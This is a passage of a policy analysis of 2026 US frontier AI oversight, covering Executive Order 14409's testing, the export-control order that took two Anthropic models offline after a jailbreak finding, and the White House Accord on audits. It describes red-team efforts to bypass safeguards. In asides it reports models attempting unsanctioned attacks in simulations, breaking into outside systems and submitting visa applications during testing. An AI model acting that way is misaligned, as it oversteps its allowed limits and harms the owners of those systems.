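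Like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, the order sets a threshold, but it specifies little of what must happen once a model reaches it. The government gets access to the model and helps choose its early users. The order doesn't require any safeguards, and section 3 has no procedure for a model that testers consider too dangerous to release. The order makes more sense as a plan to give defenders a head start, since section 2 sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches.

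### Compared with Biden's order

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Legal duty | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and red-team results | None |
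| Who tests | Developers; the US institute tested separately, by agreement | Government agencies, with a threshold set by the NSA's director |
| What the public can see | The reporting criteria; companies' reports went to the government | The order itself; the benchmark is classified |
| Consequence of a bad result | None | None |

The newer order is stronger in one respect, because it lets officials examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's test results. A threshold based on what a model can do is also closer to the original idea of the evaluation-centered program than one based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. However, a developer knows the size of a training run before it starts, but can measure hacking ability only once the model exists.

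In other respects the scheme is narrower and weaker. Companies can legally decline to take part. The tests do not cover loss of control or biological weapons, the subject of Karnofsky's worked example, although the US institute's separate agreements may still cover biological weapons. In a memorandum signed three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to a Congressional Research Service summary. That standard applies to models the government uses itself, not to the order's tests before release.

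The Congressional Research Service finds that the order broadly continues a federal approach based on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, while moving further from AI safety toward security. This supports the verdict that the earlier program continued, but only for its voluntary half. The new order does not replace the compulsory half, which was the duty to report, and this supports the verdict that the program lost force.

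The Research Service also says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. These are weaknesses in access and testing, where the case for continuity is otherwise strongest. Funding is also uncertain, because the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for the benchmark unclear.

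### The August framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished by its 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see at least some details. The official replied that just because the details were unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

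Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House briefed a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attending. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes these six large companies as taking part in the process. Attendance does not show that a company agreed to hand over a model, and Campus Technology notes that the White House announced no agreements afterward.

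Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

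A month later the definition was no clearer. In a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), one source described it as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". This is hard to reconcile with the order, which was supposed to settle the question with a measured threshold. There may be a classified threshold that these sources have not seen. If not, officials and companies are deciding case by case which models to review, and the benchmark is not yet serving its main purpose.

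The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them afterward. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the American frontier by eight months, which offers some reassurance but only postpones the problem. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face hack in July.

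Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. This makes the test results more relevant because testers see nearly the same model that customers will use. But the program's designers wanted tests during training, when a developer could still change course easily. If testers find a serious problem in the last few weeks before release, the company must either rush a fix or delay the product.

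### Which models the government has reviewed

The government began reviewing models before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and released the model widely on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month.

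Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. This somewhat supports the view that the program survived, because officials were writing down an existing practice. But most of that practice dates from the spring and summer of 2026, after Mythos, and only the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI go back to 2024.

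GPT-6 Astra is the model most likely to have been tested under the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest grade. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so any plausible threshold for hacking ability would include it.

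OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed Astra (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the review was voluntary but added, "But we of course did it." He did not say whether the August framework governed it, and OpenAI's overview doesn't mention a government review. In a lawsuit over the framework, Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models are going through the secret review now. A plaintiff's allegation is weak evidence, but this one and Altman's account together make it likely that the process is in use.

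Neither the government nor OpenAI has published the result of the Astra review, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers found anything that OpenAI had missed or whether the company changed the model in response. Outsiders learned much more from Britain's testing, because the UK institute published its finding that the same model attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

### The objections to secrecy

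Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of interest in them was redacted. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

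There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But these reasons don't apply to who reviews a model, how a company asks for a review, or what qualifies someone as a trusted partner.

Twenty-eight organizations made roughly this distinction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, structure and operational details. The signers included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for limited government, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling".

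Secrecy may also favor the largest companies. Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the previews, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Companies that have read the rules can plan releases around them instead of guessing whether their next model will count as covered, as other companies must. However, the White House did not let the companies at the briefing scan or photograph the document.

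Liu objects on the Federation of American Scientists' website that if the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake in the standard or the decisions. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. These centers don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

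The NSA may be less dominant in practice than Liu fears, because the order requires the director to consult other officials and the leaked framework involves several offices. But they all belong to the same administration. The assessors Liu proposes would give the tests a second technical opinion, but they would be only a partial remedy, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors much of their work. Liu's objection weakens the verdict that the program continued, since the old program relied partly on outside researchers to check the testers. It lends less support to the verdict that the program lost force, because outside checks would make the results more reliable without attaching any consequences to them.

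### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

Supporters of the voluntary approach see it as a workable start. Altman called the Astra review a "productive process" and expects close work with government testers to become more important as models improve. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called the order "an important step in the right direction" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). But he added that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block models that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

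The strongest argument for starting with voluntary tests is speed. Officials had a framework within two months, while Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI in the three years since Altman first testified to it. Companies may also share more with an agency that cannot punish them, as they have in Britain. This case supports the continuity verdict because it rests on the value of access and testing in themselves. Aguirre's reservation is close to the loss-of-force verdict. It is also compatible with the relocation verdict, because a federal scheme without legal duties leaves binding rules to the states and the EU. For example, the federal scheme lacks public incident reporting, while the EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

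Another group of critics denies that the scheme is voluntary. The commentary on LessWrong calls it a mandatory licensing requirement in all but name. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, makes the case in more detail. Conner argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing the government force Anthropic's models off the market. Altman called the limit "bad news" when he announced it, and OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing the model widely. Conner also warns that an administration could favor its friends when it secretly chooses trusted partners, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

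The sequence of events makes it very plausible that OpenAI was under some pressure, but it does not show how OpenAI would have acted without the Anthropic case. The company had its own reasons to cooperate, including wanting to avoid stricter rules. The think tank also has a political interest in criticizing Trump, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

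If Conner is right, the conclusion that the program lost force needs a qualification. In the summer of 2026 the federal government had more influence over the release of a frontier model than at any time under Biden, whose executive order never held back a release. But the program built on model evaluations was meant to make release depend on how a model's test results compared with a standard set in advance. The White House cited security concerns when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and neither side published a test result or a threshold that explained the request. The government could not have been applying the framework, because it did not exist yet.

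## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 shortly after the government forced a competitor's best models off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Ten days before the Commerce Department's order, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model.

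### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. The White House then asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could get past the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

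A government official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Senior officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of talks, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026).

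Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

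Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the two models for Americans as well, though its older models stayed available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would cut off Americans too and used export law to block the release for everyone. Some support for this comes from an official who told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

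### Why the letter was binding

Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to take part in testing, but Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and companies that break the regulations under that act face penalties. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those regulations. When BIS wants to stop certain transactions, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a license for them. The requirement applies immediately, without public rulemaking.

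The Commerce Department regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it announces broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was unusually broad because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including in allied countries.

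Lutnick cited two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services, such as those of China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities provided a factual basis for concern about that risk, but it knew of no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner in every country.

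### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The harder legal question is what Anthropic had exported. Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Users send prompts and receive answers, but never the model's weights or code. BIS had long held that remote use of software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were all still on the bureau's website when the firm wrote.

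Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power.

To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government also needed the "deemed export" rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country has legally exported it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to say that answering a prompt "releases" the model. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

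The essay also addresses the objection that a rival could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. This comparison assumes that distillation is about as difficult as recovering source code, but Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have copied its models' abilities this way.

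*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework plausible on its face. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on the servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein also suggested that some of a model's answers could count as technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop a cyberattack tool. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block such answers. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

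Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. He added that export law does not give officials general power to ban unsafe products.

In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department abandoned a possible alternative, President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which it considered a burden on innovation. The rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but it would not have covered ordinary use of a hosted model.

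The one lawsuit that raised these questions ended before a court settled them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government therefore benefited from the letter in practice without having to defend its legal theory to judgment.

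### What the testers had found

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on this, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

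Anthropic accepted that Amazon had found a gap but disputed its importance. It had always expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and relied on several layers of defense to limit the damage. It said the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's tests were minor and already known. Sacks said the same finding enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic later tested its claim on other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from them.

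Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on an international export control agreement, read a copy of the research and considered the behavior ordinary defensive work. Dozens of practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. However, Moussouris had received the research from Anthropic, and the public has never seen the NSA's review. A narrow gap can also worry officials because it may be a sign of more serious gaps that testers have not found yet, a possibility that Anthropic's comparison doesn't address.

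The government's fullest public explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing institute elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

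That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining danger was still too great. A published report could have explained the discrepancy, but that same month administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

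### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick's department led the technical discussions in Washington while he and Bessent were with Trump at that week's G7 summit in France. The ban was a problem at the summit because it applied to America's allies. Gizmodo reported that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked Trump for an exemption and Trump refused.

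On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's note puts this letter one week after the first, but dates them 12 and 26 June, two weeks apart.

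More than 100 American companies and government agencies got Mythos 5 back, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for these partners, but kept the right to change the list at any time. He left Fable 5 restricted, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which suggests that officials may have cared most about who was using the model. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

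Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, about two and a half weeks after the public lost access.

Anthropic also promised to give the government more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It offered staff to work alongside federal testers, computing power for their research, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a long fight with the government.

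### A consequence without a threshold

This episode is the best evidence against the verdict that the program lost its force. At the end of 2024, the only consequence of a bad test result was whatever the company had promised in its own policy. In June 2026, a federal department ordered a commercial model offline against Anthropic's wishes, and within hours, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people lost access to it.

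The sequence also resembles an if-then commitment more than critics of the order usually acknowledge. Testers found a weakness, the government restricted the model, the developer improved its safeguards, federal testers examined them, and the restriction ended. Most of those steps resemble what Shevlane and colleagues proposed.

No published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, or what would persuade it to lift a restriction. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for these criteria and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

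Anthropic warned that if officials applied the standard implied by the ban to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. Anthropic had an interest in arguing this, but it is probably right if a single narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, since the UK institute had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. But the government left models with overlapping abilities, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the market. Developers could not have learned from this case what they must fix before a release.

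As a partial remedy, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. The scale would give officials a standard for assessing findings, but it would not set the score that justifies a recall, and it would be used to assess jailbreaks of models made by some of the companies that wrote it.

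The order was not a scaling condition either. Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training a stronger one. The ban on foreign employees may have slowed the company's research, but the second letter lifted it for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein had warned that such a ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Critics on both sides of the licensing debate

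People on both sides of the debate over licensing AI models were often equally critical of the order. Transformer said truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic repeated the point in its statement and said the order lacked the transparency and technical basis that such a power requires. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some restrictions on exporting frontier models might be justified, but wanted Congress to write a process with consistent standards.

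From the opposite side, the libertarian Cato Institute objected that the government had acted in secret, without warning and on doubtful authority. It added that if hacking ability was the reason, other developers should have received letters too. The R Street Institute, which also favors limited government, argued that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That objection holds for software people can copy, including open-weight models, but it is weak for a hosted model, which Anthropic could switch off centrally.

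Many critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it tried to limit military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the order, because Jassy's warning was independent of the Pentagon's dispute and the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. But it may help explain why Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request.

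### The effect on voluntary testing

Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, and the government took the model offline anyway. The Cato Institute wrote that Anthropic and other companies had talked to officials repeatedly about cyber risks, and would now have to keep "looking over their shoulder" for the next improvised enforcement decision. A developer might share less, since any weakness it reveals could become grounds for a ban. Its partners might also hesitate to report what they find for the same reason.

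Kessler told the committee almost the opposite. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the process in the June executive order. On this view, the voluntary scheme works because of that threat.

So far the visible evidence favors Kessler. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, and Anthropic promised more access than before. But outsiders can count agreements more easily than they can judge how candid companies are. A frightened company may hand over its model on time and still avoid looking hard for problems, or avoid writing them down. The British institute gets generous access partly because its findings have few consequences for developers, and American testers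 can no longer promise the same.

### Whether the government has used the power again

No second letter of this kind to an AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. BIS sends such letters privately, so there may have been others, although a ban on a widely used model would be hard to hide.

In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on Trump's task force on superintelligence, renewed the threat. He vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Both he and Kessler tied the use of such powers to a company's cooperation, and neither named a level of danger that would trigger it.

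In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a formal rule on remote access to hardware. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers now need a license for advanced chips used to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule is public, and BIS has much clearer authority over physical chips than over access to models. BIS has issued no comparable rule for models, so the Fable case is still developers' only guide to what would get their next model banned.

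## The White House Accord and the bills before Congress

After the Fable episode, federal officials had shown they could stop a release but had published no rule for when they would do it again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump took a gentler approach, signing an accord with the heads of six companies in which the companies promised to control their own models and have outsiders check the controls. The same day, one senator's objection blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, one of which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

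### Four layers on one page

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, did not sign, and neither did any company from outside the United States. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" here refers broadly to AI.

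The accord fits on one page and consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes most of the text. The signers set no dates in September but agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates from a White House statement.

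| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
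| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers more than the government's tests under Executive Order 14409, which deal only with hacking. The companies promised to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. The promise about hacking was topical because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems that year. Shevlane and colleagues had asked for much the same monitoring in 2023.

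However, the accord has no thresholds. A company that finds a dangerous capability should deal with it promptly, but it has not promised to hold the model back in the meantime. Compared with the Seoul commitments, the accord adds outside checks but drops the scaling condition. The omission is notable because, according to the same ANI report, technology executives had been suggesting before the summit that companies slow frontier development or risk losing control of it.

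The text also sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), though courts usually enforce a constitution. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which describes the arrangement more accurately.

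The signers wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Even if Congress codified the four steps exactly as written, the law would require auditing without limiting release or scaling.

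### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Twenty months earlier, Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

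An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The Force had not yet formally met, but its leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did not say what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

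The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, members commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will assess risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area brings loss of control back into a federal document on AI risk, after the US institute's 2025 mandate and the June 2026 order both left it out.

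Two of the Force's projects relate directly to the accord. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on it, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a White House account, no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

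The December dates, which came out of a meeting between the Force's leaders and the six companies, are the Force's most concrete achievement so far. They replace a vague promise with one that anyone can check on 1 January. As of 6 December, 25 days before the deadline, no signer appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord.

Michael's threat in October to use export controls against uncooperative companies may make the accord harder to ignore than its text suggests. But if companies comply because they fear Michael, the penalty depends on whether he and his colleagues consider a company cooperative, and may have little to do with an auditor's findings.

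### What changes when the company hires the tester

The accord leaves government testing in place. The reviews under Executive Order 14409 and the developers' agreements with CAISSI, the US institute, are separate from it. But the accord's four layers give CAISSI no role, and the administration now has a second arrangement for who checks AI models.

| | Tests by the US institute | Audits under the accord |
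|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The government | The company |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, $10 million a year | The company |
| What the tester examines | Mainly what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" |
| Who gets the results | The developer and federal officials; the public until June 2026 | A committee of the company's board |
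| What a bad result requires | Nothing | The committee must see that the company fixes the problem |

The change in what the tester examines may matter most. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 90 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, and an auditor confirms that it does. The filter is operating as intended, but it falls far short of Karnofsky's standard for weapons advice. A conscientious auditor would ask whether the 90 percent target was high enough, but the accord does not require it.

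The order of the deadlines makes this worse. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum internal standards are due, so the auditor will start work before there is a standard to audit against. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but it would then be judging rules it helped write.

There is still a good case for private auditors, partly because they can be in place quickly. The companies are due to have them within about three months of signing the accord, whereas Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Private firms can also pay more than the government for the few people who know how to test these models, and CAISSI has had trouble keeping both staff and directors.

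Auditors can also examine things that tests of a finished model miss, such as how a company uses its models internally, how it protects their weights, and whether its managers listen to its safety staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. An internal team would not have prevented that on its own, but a board committee that heard the same warning from an outsider might have.

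The accord also covers Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five developers with announced institute testing agreements in May 2026. All six signers agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, so repeated audits could gradually produce methods that a regulator could adopt. Karnofsky sketched roughly this path to regulation in 2024.

The main objection is that auditors have a financial reason to please the companies that hire them. The market has only six clients, and an auditor that embarrasses one may worry about losing the others. For now, though, qualified auditors are scarce and all six companies need one by the same date, so a good auditor can insist on decent terms. That advantage will shrink as more auditors enter the market.

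One of METR's reviews led Anthropic to prepare changes to a risk report, but Anthropic heavily redacted a later assessment. Nothing in the accord would prevent a company from heavily redacting an audit or never publishing it. The signers wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but people who cannot read the audits have to trust the companies' descriptions of them.

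Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and investors still find the audits useful. But American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited and to publish the auditor's opinion. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the audit firms. The accord borrows parts of this system, including the committee of independent directors, but it has no legal requirement for audits, no published opinions and no body that inspects the auditors. The committee may also be less independent at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him.

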